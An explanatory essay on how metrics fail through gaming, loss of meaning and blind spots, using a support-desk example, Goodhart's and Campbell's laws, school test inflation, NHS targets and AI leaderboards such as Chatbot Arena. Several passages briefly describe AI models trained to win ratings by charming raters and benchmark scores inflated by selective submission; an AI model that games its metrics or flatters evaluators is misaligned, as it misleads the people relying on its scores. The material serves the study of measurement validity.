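# How metrics fail: gaming, loss of meaning and blind spots, and the remedy each one needs

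## What a score is meant to track and the three ways it can fail

A metric is a number that people use in place of something they cannot measure directly. Schools use test results in place of learning, police forces use the share of crimes they solve in place of good policing, and AI developers use benchmark results (marks on a fixed set of problems) in place of a model's ability. This is usually sensible, because the real thing is slow, expensive or impossible to observe. But a metric can fail in three ways. Pressure can change the number without changing the thing it stands for, the number's meaning can change while the number stays the same, or something can fail that never affected the number.

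### Target, instrument, score and use

Suppose a company runs a telephone support desk. After each call, it texts the customer and asks them to rate the help from 0 to 100. Once a month, a manager averages the replies. This month the average is 60.

The manager wants to know how well the desk helps the company's customers. This is the target, the quantity someone wants to know or improve. The 60 is the score, the number that stands in for the target. The instrument is the procedure that produces the score. It includes the question in the text message, who receives the message, how soon after the call it arrives, how many people answer and how the manager averages the answers. A change in any of these can move the score even if the desk works as before.

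The evidence a score needs also depends on how the manager uses it. The manager might compare this month's 60 with last month's 64, pay the agents a bonus based on the score, or compare it with an outside contractor's 70 and send the work there. Comparing two months only requires that the survey worked the same way in both. Comparing two desks requires that they take similar calls, because a contractor who handles only easy calls, such as password resets, will score very well. Paying a bonus requires that the score stay accurate once the agents have a reason to raise it, and a year of surveys with no money attached is no evidence of that.

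Testing specialists call this validity. The joint testing standards of three American professional bodies in education and psychology define it as the degree to which "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for their proposed uses. By this definition, someone who calls a survey valid must also say what it is a valid sign of and for which decision. Shepard (2016), an education researcher, defends the definition because it treats interpretation and use as one idea, whereas others would settle what a score means before considering its uses. Critics reply that it confuses what a score means with whether anyone should act on it. They have a point, since a doctor can choose the wrong treatment even when the thermometer is accurate. For someone who runs a metric, though, the combined definition is probably safer, because people often collect evidence for one use and then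 rely on it for another.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines the reports that companies testing automated cars in California have had to file with the state. Under the older rules, these listed miles driven and "disengagements", the moments when the automated driving stopped and a person took over. The reports are a useful record of one company's testing, but they are close to useless for ranking companies by safety, even if every entry is accurate, because each company chose its own vehicles, routes and testing strategy. A safer car tested on difficult city streets could easily log more disengagements than a less safe car tested in a quiet suburb. The reports also left out simulation, private roads and some of the work done outside California.

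Federal crash reports have a different gap because they count crashes but not exposure, such as miles driven. Suppose two fleets report ten crashes each, one after a million miles and the other after ten million. Their crash rates differ tenfold, so comparing the counts is misleading even if neither company cheats. Comparing rates may not settle much either, because severe crashes are so rare that showing a difference between systems takes hundreds of millions of miles. Lin and colleagues want anyone comparing systems to state beforehand the capability being compared, the outcome that counts, each system's exposure, the conditions, and the comparator.

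### A simple model of a score

A short equation is enough to separate the three failures:

S = a·T1 + G + e

S is the score. T1 is the part of the target that the instrument picks up; for the support desk, it is the quality of the help callers get once they reach an agent. The number a is how strongly the instrument responds to T1, so when a = 1, each extra point of quality adds one point to the score. G is whatever moves the score without serving the target. The last term, e, is noise.

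The equation leaves out another part of the target, T2, which is whether customers can reach an agent at all. The company texts its survey only to people who have spoken to an agent, so callers who give up in the queue never receive it, and T2 cannot affect S.

Noise is the easiest of these to deal with. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and 100 customers reply, chance alone will typically shift the monthly average by about 25/√100, or 2.5 points. With 10,000 replies, that shrinks to a quarter of a point. People who distrust a metric often ask for more data, but more data reduces only the noise and does nothing about a, G or T2, so an average of 10,000 replies can be very precise and still wrong. The examples below set e to zero.

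A desk in decent order might start with T1 = 60, T2 = 60, a = 1 and G = 0, which gives S = 60. Each failure then changes something different.

| Case | T1 | T2 | a | G | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 60 | 1 | 0 | 60 |
| Gaming | 60 | 60 | 1 | 20 | 80 |
| Decay | 45 | 60 | 1.33 | 0 | 60 |
| Blind spot | 60 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 60 |

In the gaming case, the manager ties a bonus to the rating. Agents start telling callers at the end of calls that anything under 90 counts against them, and a few hand out vouchers. G rises to 20 and the score to 80, while callers get the same help as before. Pressure means any reward, penalty, selection or training that depends on the score. Gaming is any movement of the score in the rewarded direction that pressure causes without a matching change in the target.

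Gaming can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a company asks callers to rate its support agents and never mentions the ratings to the agents, but each year renews the contracts of those with the highest ones. After a few years, more of its agents will be good at charming callers, whether or not they are good at fixing problems, even if none of them ever thought about the ratings. Training an AI model to earn high ratings can have the same result.

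Decay can happen without a bonus. Over two years the desk loses its most experienced agents and T1 falls to 45. Meanwhile, customers get used to apps where anything below top marks counts as a complaint, and they start rating more generously everywhere. Each point of real quality now adds 1.33 points to the score, so the score is still 60 (45 × 1.33). The manager sees no change and concludes that the desk coped well with the departures. Decay is a change in what someone can infer about the target from a given score, when the change can't be detected from the score alone.

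Decay does not require an exact cancellation like this, which would be a coincidence. If T1 falls to 50 and a rises to 1.1, the score slips to 55, and a drop of ten points looks like a drop of five. Decay can also hide an improvement. If T1 climbs to 75 while customers start rating more harshly and a falls to 0.8, the score is still 60 and the agents get no credit. The change can also come through G. A price cut that improves customers' mood might permanently raise G by a few points. No reward caused that rise, so it isn't gaming, but a score of 60 would then mean worse service than it did before.

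A blind spot is a part of the target that has no effect on the score. In this case, an update to the phone menu introduces a fault that hangs up on most callers who choose "billing", and T2 falls to 20. The instrument and the agents work as well as before, and the callers who get through receive the same help and give the same ratings, so S stays at 60. If the two parts of the target matter equally, the desk's overall performance has fallen from 60 to 40.

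Whether something is a blind spot depends on how the score is used, for the same reason that validity does. A manager who uses the ratings only to decide which agents need coaching has no particular need to know about the phone menu, but does need to know about it when telling the board that customers can rely on the desk.

The score alone is not enough to tell these cases apart, because it depends on several unknowns. Three of the four rows in the table show 60, and a desk whose quality has fallen to 45 but whose agents have talked their ratings up by 15 would also score 60. A score of 80 might be due to the vouchers, or the desk might really have improved to 80. Tracking the same score for longer doesn't solve this, because each new reading also depends on several unknowns.

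The three-way division is a working classification, not an established one. Other writers divide the subject differently. For example, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the harm from optimising for a metric into several kinds.

### Where Goodhart's and Campbell's laws come from

Goodhart's law, one of the best-known warnings about metrics, began as a joke about monetary policy. In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, and his colleague Andrew Crockett published estimates of Britain's demand for money, which is how much money people and firms hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, which suggested that interest rates alone should keep the money supply in check. The Bank took this as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending, and it removed them in 1971.

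Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". Bank lending and broad money (the measure that includes interest-bearing deposits) grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could explain. The equation had broken down within a couple of years. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, attributes much of this to the reform itself, which freed banks to compete for deposits. They offered such good rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing their loans straight back in a bank. Narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main measure, continued to behave as the equations predicted, which counts against the critics who blamed lax policy. Most developed countries had similar trouble in those years, and almost everywhere the measure the central bank had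 picked broke down the most.

That pattern was the basis for what Goodhart calls a "jocular footnote", written for a conference in Australia in 1975. Manheim and Garrabrant give its wording as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains the idea with wedding rings. Ring sales in April may well predict weddings in June and births a year or so later, and the correlation is real. But if a government rationed rings to slow population growth, couples would soon marry without them. The correlation depended on customs that the policy gave people a reason to change.

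Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, had reached a similar view by a different route. He held that the more a society relies on a number for its decisions, the more people will corrupt the number and the more the number will distort the work it was supposed to monitor. Campbell's law is usually cited to 1976, but versions of it go back to 1969, and Manheim and Garrabrant think it arguably has precedence.

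The second half of that matters for the model, and Campbell's police example shows both halves. Officers under pressure over the share of crimes they solve can avoid recording a complaint until they have solved it, which raises G and little else. They can also reward a burglar caught in the act for confessing to old burglaries. The more he admits to, the lighter his sentence, and some of the confessions are probably false. This raises the score but makes justice worse. On the support desk, agents who spend the end of every call trying to get a high rating have less time for the next caller. T1 might fall to 55 while G rises to 25, and the manager would still see an 80.

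Most people know the idea in a later form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The sentence comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's essay on the audit of British universities, which took the idea from a chapter by Keith Hoskin. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry on open scholarship, notes that the remark was about examination results. Once everybody expects a good degree, degrees are less useful for telling graduates apart. In Strathern's sentence, "target" means a goal that someone sets for the measure. In the terms of the support desk example, a measure with such a goal would be a score under pressure, and "target" means the thing the score was supposed to stand for.

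Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern all wrote about what happens when people act on a number, but decay and blind spots can arise even when nobody does. Customers can change their rating habits, and a phone menu can fail, at a company that has never paid a bonus or shown the ratings to its agents. Campbell's favourite contrast, between Chicago's census figures and its election returns, includes an example of a blind spot. He thought the census deserved more trust, although officials guarded the ballot far more closely, because votes decided jobs and money, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions for decades. Yet the census still had a blind spot, because it undercounted young Black men.

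## Telling the three kinds of failure apart

Gaming, loss of meaning and a blind spot can all leave the support desk with the same score, so the manager needs a second measurement to tell them apart. Because a second measurement costs money, the manager can first use the desk's own records to check two simpler explanations, that the score moved by chance or that someone changed how the company produces it.

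### Noise and changed definitions

Suppose the average rating fell from 64 last month to 60 this month. With 100 replies a month, chance typically shifts each average by about 2.5 points, and the difference between them by about 2.5 × √2, or 3.5. Even with no change at the desk, two months would differ by four points or more about a quarter of the time, so there is no failure to diagnose yet. With 10,000 replies a month, the same drop would be far too large to be due to chance.

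The next thing to check is whether the measurement itself has changed. A new question, a text message that arrives a day later or a rule that drops very short calls can suddenly move the average. The best check is to apply the old and new versions to the same cases, for example by recalculating last year's average without the short calls.

This is harder when the instrument includes people's judgement. *A Methodology for Assessing the Risk of Metric Failure in LLMs* (2025) lists "label drift" among the ways that metrics for AI language models fail in finance. Experts grade a model's answers, and over time new guidelines change what they accept as, say, "factual". The suggested remedy is to keep dated versions of the guidelines and track how well the graders agree. A bank could also have today's experts regrade answers first graded two years ago, without seeing the old grades. If the new grades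 are lower, stricter grading may explain a fall in the model's marks.

The manager can look up a recorded change and allow for it, but if the graders' standards shifted without anyone noticing, the score has already lost some of its meaning.

### Comparing the score with an audit measure

If neither explanation is enough, the manager needs an audit measure, a second measurement of the same target that carries no reward or penalty. Reviewers from another department could grade a random sample of recorded calls without seeing the customers' ratings, and the company could choose not to use those grades to set pay.

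Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies of how researchers evaluate AI language models and test their safety. In *EvalSafetyGap*, they require this comparison before any diagnosis, so even a suspiciously high score is not evidence of failure until someone has measured the target independently. They also warn that an audit that reuses the score's test questions or grader can share the score's errors, in which case the two will agree even though both are wrong.

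In *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, Weon and Kang (2026) examined their score for detecting when two AI models disagreed about whether to refuse a request. The score compared the wording of the first 50 characters of each model's response. Its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random true case above a random false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing) was 0.985 when judged by a simple check for refusal keywords in the same 50 characters, but only 0.592 when judged by a reading of the complete responses. One model tended to open with a stock phrase about its thinking process and the other with a stock refusal, so the score and the keyword check both registered a disagreement even when both models went on to refuse.

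People can dispute what counts as a refusal, and this result did not hold up when Weon and Kang varied the labels. So they ran a more controlled test on questions with right and wrong answers, changing only how much of each response the score and the simple check could read. The score looked most convincing at 50 characters, but it was also worst at identifying correct answers there. Its AUC against the simple check was 0.184 higher than its AUC against correctness. From 120 characters on, the gap was never more than 0.045.

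The support desk could easily make the same mistake. If the auditor phones the customers who received vouchers and asks whether they were happy, the vouchers will raise both numbers. Reviewing recorded calls is better, provided the reviewers judge whether the agent fixed the problem and ignore how friendly everyone sounded.

Audits are noisy too, so one small sample that disagrees with the score is only weak evidence that the score is wrong. An overall match can also hide errors within groups. *PROXIMA* (2026), a method for judging quick stand-in metrics in online experiments, looks for groups of users in which the stand-in gives the wrong signal despite a high correlation overall. At the support desk, ratings might match the audit on average because they overstate the help businesses get and understate the help households get. The manager would only find this out by comparing the ratings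 with the audit separately for each group.

Sometimes nobody can measure the target a second time. *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (van Thiel and Leeuw, 2002) suggests consulting outside sources, such as an ombudsman or a panel of clients, or examining the measuring system itself. This examination would ask how many of an organisation's tasks have an indicator, who designed the indicators and which results the organisation leaves out of its reports. The answers show where a failure could happen, so they are weaker evidence than an audit's finding that one did.

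### Working out what moved

An auditor should measure T1, the part of the target that the instrument picks up, separately from T2, the part it misses. A single overall figure cannot distinguish decay from a blind spot. Suppose the two parts matter equally, and the overall figure is 50 while the score stays at 60. This is decay if the agents' help (T1) fell to 40 while access to the desk (T2) stayed at 60, and a blind spot if help stayed at 60 while access fell to 40.

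The manager can tell them apart by having reviewers grade recorded calls, which covers T1, and having someone place test calls through every option on the phone menu, which covers T2.

| Score | Audit of the covered part | Audit of the uncovered part | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Flat | Flat | Gaming, if pressure caused the rise |
| Flat | Falls | Flat | Decay, or gaming that hides a decline |
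| Flat | Flat | Falls | Blind spot |
| Flat | Falls | Falls | Blind spot, plus decay or gaming |
| Rises | Rises | Falls | Gaming through a blind spot |
| Falls | Falls | Flat | None: the score is doing its job |

The test can't check an uncovered part that nobody has thought of. But a good result on the covered part is useful, because if customers are complaining while the recorded calls are as good as ever, the manager knows to look elsewhere.

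Decay can make a score fall instead of leaving it flat. Van Thiel and Leeuw describe how the Dutch police solved a shrinking share of crimes while they arrested more offenders and the courts punished more of them. More of the crime was violent, and the indicator gave a serious crime no more weight than a minor one. The police were also catching more groups who had committed a single crime together, such as vandalism, so each arrest solved fewer crimes on average. Arrests are an imperfect audit measure, since they count activity and are weak evidence of safety, but the rise in arrests is a good reason to doubt that the police had become worse at their job.

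Once the audit has found a gap between the score and the covered part, the manager can compare scores and audit grades agent by agent to tell whether G (points that don't reflect the target) or a (the score's response to real quality) has changed. Suppose three agents have audit grades of 45, 60 and 75. If G has risen by 20, they will score 65, 80 and 95. If a has risen to 1.33, they will score 60, 80 and 100. The average is 80 in both cases, so comparing only averages could miss the difference.

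Gaming can change either G or a, so a change in a does not by itself show decay. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) shows this with a model of people who face a published scoring formula, such as one for credit. The formula multiplies some fact about each person, x, by a weight w. A person can inflate x by an amount m, which adds w·m to the result. In the simplest version, the person gives up k·m²/2 to do this, where k measures how difficult manipulation is. The best choice is m = w/k, so everyone's result is too high by the same amount, w²/k, and G rises.

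The cost may instead depend on the size of the lie relative to the truth, which Hennessy and Goodhart think may be more realistic for financial statements. A company with large real earnings can then hide a larger exaggeration. The best choice becomes m = (w/k)·x, and the error grows in proportion to x, so pressure alone raises the value of a.

So the manager also needs evidence about the cause. Ulurmak and Kurban distinguish four levels of it. The weakest is a symptom, such as ratings that rise while the audit grades don't. The second is an association, such as a rise that occurs only in teams with a bonus. The third is an intervention, in which the company gives the bonus to some teams but not to similar ones, then tracks both the ratings and the audit grades. The strongest is an account of the mechanism that holds up against other explanations, supported by evidence such as recordings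 of agents asking for a 90 and ratings that drop when they stop asking. Ulurmak and Kurban would allow causal language only for the last two levels, and they place their own comparison of ten AI models mainly at the first two.

They also want researchers to state in advance what would count against a diagnosis, because anyone determined enough can reinterpret any score as a failure. For the desk, that might mean agreeing beforehand that the agents have earned their bonus if the audit grades rise as much as the ratings.

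### How other classifications divide the subject

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways that optimising for a metric can break its link with the goal:

- **Regressional:** choosing whatever scores highest also selects for lucky errors, so the winner is usually worse than its score.
- **Extremal:** optimisation pushes the metric into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for.
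- **Causal:** the person in charge acts on the relationship and changes it in doing so. Someone who builds many windmills in a windy area may alter the wind.
- **Adversarial:** other people with goals of their own change the relationship, as employees do when they angle for a bonus.

Causal and adversarial effects often show up as gaming. An extremal effect looks more like decay, except that pressure causes it. A regressional effect is selection acting on the noise term, e. Selection is a form of pressure, so this technically counts as gaming too, but the remedy is just to measure the winners again.

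All four effects start with optimisation, so they don't fully match the three kinds of failure. They don't cover customers who start rating more generously of their own accord, or a phone menu that breaks when nobody is trying to raise a score. The closest match to a blind spot is the case where the goal has several causes and the metric reflects only some of them. Manheim and Garrabrant treat this mainly as extra error. That is risky because someone running a metric may then expect a larger sample to help, and it doesn't help with a blind spot.

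Some readers object that "adversarial" is too broad. It covers both an employee who falsifies the figures and one who follows a badly designed bonus scheme to the letter, though the first case needs an auditor and the second a better scheme. The category also depends on who is acting, while the regressional and extremal categories depend on statistics, so a single case can seem to fit two categories. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of someone who gains power and notices that people agree with them more often. This is adversarial if people are flattering them on purpose, but it feels closer to regressional if people defer without meaning to.

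Another objection is that regressional effects aren't what Goodhart meant. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person available is unlikely to be the best player, so a coach who picks by height will be disappointed. Yet height still predicts ability as well as it did before, whereas Goodhart's law requires the relationship to collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories don't match the original discussion, and Goodhart and Hennessy later modelled the law as deliberate manipulation. The objection seems right about what Goodhart meant. The coach still has a problem, but it belongs with the check for noise.

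*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) uses a simpler division, drawn from educational testing, with two kinds of failure. A test can be too broad, so that something other than the intended ability affects the marks. Messick calls this construct-irrelevant variance, and it corresponds closely to G. A test can also be too narrow and miss part of the ability. He calls this construct underrepresentation, and it corresponds to T2. Messick thinks every assessment has both problems, which is a good reason to keep looking after finding one.

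Messick's definitions don't depend on pressure. A science test with difficult wording lowers the marks of pupils who read poorly, and a reading test with a famous passage raises the marks of those who already know it, even if nobody has anything to gain. Messick also points out that people can disagree about what is irrelevant. Skill at explaining mathematics might distort a test of mathematical knowledge but belong in a test of a wider mathematical ability. Messick has no separate category for decay, although he calls validity "an evolving property" that testers have to keep checking.

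The three kinds of failure fit public management worst. *On the unintended consequences of publishing performance data in the public sector* (Smith, 1995) lists eight problems. *Performance Measurement in the New NHS* (Goddard and Smith, 2001) defines them for Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and adds a ninth, complacency, for organisations content to be average.

| Smith's term | What happens | Nearest kind of failure |
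|---|---|---|
| Tunnel vision | Managers neglect whatever has no indicator | Blind spot, made worse by pressure |
| Sub-optimisation | A unit meets its own goals at the expense of the whole organisation | Blind spot |
| Myopia | Managers neglect results that take years to appear | Blind spot |
| Measure fixation | Staff pursue the number instead of its purpose | Gaming |
| Misrepresentation | Staff manipulate or invent data | Gaming |
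| Misinterpretation | Readers draw the wrong conclusion from the data | None |
| Gaming | Managers hold back to get easier targets later | None |
| Ossification | A rigid measure discourages new methods | Partly decay |

Measure fixation is the clearest match. When emergency departments had to see patients within five minutes, some hospitals hired a "hello nurse", who greeted patients in time to meet the target and did little else.

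Smith uses "gaming" in a confusingly different sense. A hospital manager who could cut costs by 5% might cut them by only 2%, because a larger saving would lead to a tougher target next year. Pressure has made the hospital's real performance worse, but the reported 2% is accurate, so an audit would find nothing wrong with the metric. Misinterpretation doesn't fit the three kinds of failure either, because a reader can draw the wrong conclusion from a sound number, as when someone blames a clinic for missed appointments that have more to do with its patients.

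Ossification partly fits. In Goddard and Smith's example, judging hospitals on how many gynaecology patients they treat as day cases may discourage them from adopting newer techniques that need only an outpatient visit. As those techniques spread, a low day-case rate could become a sign of modern care. Ossification was the only one of the eight that nobody brought up in a survey of 104 British primary head teachers that van Thiel and Leeuw cite, so it may be the rarest in practice or the hardest to notice from inside.

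Ulurmak and Kurban's framework is about what they call proxy–target divergence, where a score improves while an independent measure of the target stagnates, worsens or remains uncertain. This is almost exactly the pattern that gaming produces. But because the score has to improve, the definition excludes cases where the score stays flat while the target falls, as often happens with both decay and blind spots. Ulurmak and Kurban do list poor coverage, which is a blind spot, among the reasons a benchmark can differ from the ability it stands for. They also match Manheim and Garrabrant's four effects to symptoms in AI, such as a model whose results depend on the format of the question, and stress that a symptom alone isn't enough to identify its cause.

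Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* offers the scheme closest to asking which term moved. It sorts failures by whether someone was wrong about which things affect which, how strongly they do so, or how chance behaves. For the support desk, those errors would be overlooking the phone menu, misjudging a and misjudging e. It separately classifies failures by whether the belief was wrong from the start, went out of date or became wrong because of the person's own action. Separating the error from its cause is helpful because either customers' habits or a bonus can raise a. But the scheme is about choosing an action based on mistaken beliefs about the world, so someone who only reads a monthly score has to adapt it.

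### Mixed cases and when the label matters

Gaming often exploits a blind spot. The NHS once promised that no patient would spend more than two years on the waiting list for an operation, and the average recorded wait fell. But waits were counted only after a patient's first hospital consultation, and hospitals had been postponing those consultations. Patients were waiting as long as before, and more of the wait went uncounted. Van Thiel and Leeuw argue that deliberate distortion of this kind is possible only where the conditions for accidental distortion already exist, as they did here, because the metric already left out the time before the consultation.

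The target covered only the wait after the consultation. That wait really had become shorter, so an audit of it would have found nothing wrong. The evidence of gaming would have come from the rest of the wait, which grew once there was a target.

Gaming that goes on for long enough can also look like decay. The agents' help might get worse over several years, enough to lower their ratings to 45, while they learn to talk the ratings back up to 60. A new manager would see a flat line and might blame changing customer habits, especially if the bonus is so old that nobody thinks of it as a change. This is still gaming, because without the bonus the score would have fallen to 45. Ending the bonus for some teams would help show whether it is the cause, but not conclusively, since agents may keep their habits long after it ends.

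The manager needs to identify the kind of failure only if the answer would change what they do next. In the waiting-list case, starting the clock when a family doctor refers the patient would count the missing time whether hospitals had delayed consultations on purpose or were short of doctors. For the desk with a flat score of 60, the right response depends on the cause. If customers have become more generous, the manager can convert the new ratings to the old scale and keep using them. If the agents are talking the ratings up, subtracting 15 points from everyone penalises the honest agents and gives them a reason to join in. Even in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, where the statistician corrects perfectly for manipulation, people still spend resources on manipulation that no longer gains them anything.

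Misdiagnosing a failure can also make things worse. Goddard and Smith note that asking a hospital to beat its own past results is a remedy for complacency but rewards managers who hold back. Comparing the hospital with similar ones removes that reward, but a hospital in the middle of the table may then decide it is doing well enough.

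## Testing whether pressure has inflated a score

Pressure can inflate a score in three ways. Selection on noise favours lucky scores. People can shift their effort to whatever the instrument counts, or they can manipulate the instrument by changing answers, recorded times or the test itself. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, list examples of the last two in American schools, where teachers may coach pupils for a particular test, move lesson time to tested material, or cheat.

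No single check detects luck, coaching and tampering. Retesting the top scorers shows how much of their lead was luck, but it won't reveal coaching, because pupils coached for one test will do just as well on another of the same kind. Checking answer sheets for tampering won't reveal coaching either.

### Selection on noise

Suppose a company ranks its support agents by their average ratings. These scores have a mean of 60, a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.8. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between agents rather than noise.

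An agent who scores 80 is 2 standard deviations above the mean. If both quality and noise follow a bell curve, the best estimate of that agent's real quality is 60 + 0.8 × 20 = 76, or 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. The agent's expected score next time is also 76, because luck is unlikely to repeat.

The same thing happens at the bottom of the ranking. If the manager sends the lowest-scoring agents on a training course, their ratings will probably rise afterwards even if the course is useless.

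Picking the best of several entries has a similar effect. Suppose 10 entries are equally good and each score has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 10 points. The highest score will be about 15.4 points too high on average, because the largest of 10 random draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard errors above the mean.

| Number of equally good entries | Average excess in the best score, in standard errors |
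|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

The first few extra entries add the most to the excess. Going from 1 entry to 10 adds more than twice as much as going from 10 to 50. Measuring each entry with four times as much data halves the standard error, and therefore the excess.

This arithmetic is central to a dispute about Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models. Visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model then works out each AI model's score from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that some companies could test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers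 worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

With 27 private versions, Meta had the chance to benefit from a lucky score, but Singh and colleagues couldn't see how those versions had scored or tell how much Meta gained, if anything. So they ran their own experiment, submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

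LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped, so the two scores were consistent with ordinary noise. This is right: if those margins are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and two identical models would typically score about 12 points apart. But a company exploits this noise when it publishes the better of two scores. On average, it would gain about 6 points by picking the better of two identical entries and about 22 by picking the best of 27.

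The two sides disagree much more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues also simulated a company that tests many versions of a model. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in their summary but about 50 points from 20 in their main text, and these can't both be right for the same simulation. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, so the simulation was no evidence of what happens on the real site. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table gives the same figure for 50 equally good entries with a standard error of about 5 points, so luck alone could plausibly produce a gain of that size.

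Real versions of a model are rarely identical, though. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, and the versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models in between. Some of that gap may be luck, but one version may also have been better at winning votes. LMArena thinks it is good if testing helps companies find their best model. This is true if the ranking is meant to measure what the site's visitors prefer. It is less clear if people read the ranking as a measure of general ability, because a company can choose, or train, a model that suits these voters and is no better at anything else.

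Singh and colleagues found some evidence that such training works. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence of how people would vote. Even so, it is a fairly clear example of effort shifting to what is measured.

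The test for selection on noise is to measure the winner again and use only the new data. LMArena says the bias fades to zero as new votes arrive. If a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, LMArena planned to mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. But the bias fades slowly when old and new votes are combined. If the first 3,000 votes give a score 11 points too high and the next 3,000 are accurate, the combined score is still about 5.5 points too high.

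A single winner's score can also fall by chance, so one drop is weak evidence. If most winners' scores drop when nothing else has changed, luck probably inflated their first scores. If the scores hold steady, luck was not the main problem, but gaming could still be inflating them, because a model that flatters voters will also flatter the next 2,000 voters.

### Comparing gains with an audit measure

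The best way to find out whether effort has shifted to what a test counts is to compare gains on the test with gains on an audit measure. In Kentucky in the 1990s, schools with significant gains on the state test received money, and the state could take over schools whose scores fell or kept failing to rise, according to FairTest's *Kentucky's Assessment Program*.

Scores on Kentucky's state test rose quickly. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) investigated whether the gains were real, partly by comparing them with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that a sample of pupils takes without any reward or penalty for their schools. Kentucky had designed its own test to measure similar skills. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters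 of a standard deviation on the state test but slipped slightly on NAEP. *Testing Expert Sees ‘Illusions of Progress’ Under NCLB* (Cech, 2008) reports that Koretz later called the state gains "bogus" because parents care whether their children can read, and much less about how they do on the state test.

Texas had a similar but less extreme pattern. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared fourth graders in 1994 with those in 1998. Reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. The state test also showed black and Hispanic pupils catching up with white pupils in reading, but NAEP did not. One possible reason is that low-scoring schools, which often had many minority pupils, were under the most pressure and did more test preparation.

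A score can be inflated even when there has been real progress. In fourth-grade mathematics, NAEP scores in Texas rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, much more than in the country as a whole. Scores on the state test rose even more, though over slightly different years. Pupils had probably learned a good deal of mathematics, but the state scores overstated their progress.

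A large gap between the two trends shows that the gains don't carry over to another test of the same subject, but not why. Teachers might have coached pupils for certain types of question, changed pupils' answers or simply taught the state's curriculum. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* uses the last explanation to defend the Texas results. If pupils are taught a state's curriculum, their scores should rise faster on a test of that curriculum than on a general one.

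This is a good objection when the gap is small, but it is less convincing in a case like Kentucky's, where reading scores rose a lot on one test and not at all on the other. Koretz also argued in Education Week (2008) that a close match with a curriculum doesn't prevent inflation, noting that Kentucky's test followed the state's standards. Coaching works when teachers can predict a test's content, format or scoring, and a test that closely follows published standards can be easier to predict.

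Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, say that gains on two tests should differ somewhat even when they are real. They think comparing the gains is useful only when the gap is very large. A more sensitive method is to find out which parts of the performance improved and compare them with what people infer from the score. For example, if pupils improve only on fractions questions in the usual format, they may have made real progress with those questions, but the improvement is poor evidence that they understand fractions.

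Small gaps can also be noise. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared two-year trends on state tests and NAEP between 2009 and 2024. The state trends were 0.05 standard deviations higher on average. If that gap continued for ten years on the same test, it would add up to 0.25, about as much as smaller classes raised third-grade reading scores in Tennessee. The average gap therefore matters, but it is too small to diagnose inflation in any one state, because NAEP's two-year trends had a reliability of only 0.45, which means that more than half of the variation among them was error.

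The size of the samples helps to explain why. A state's NAEP sample for one subject and grade typically has about 1,750 pupils. Even if each pupil were chosen separately at random, the standard error of a change between two years would be about √2/√1750, or 0.034 standard deviations. In practice the error is larger, because the pupils come from only about 100 schools and pupils at the same school tend to be alike. Chance could therefore easily produce a gap of 0.05 standard deviations in one state, but not a gap of 0.75.

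A change in the state test can also cause a false alarm. reardon and colleagues looked for gaps above 0.15 and searched old records for test changes that nobody had told them about. To avoid seeing only what they expected, they mixed in cases with small gaps and checked them all without knowing which were which. They found a few test changes, all in cases with large gaps.

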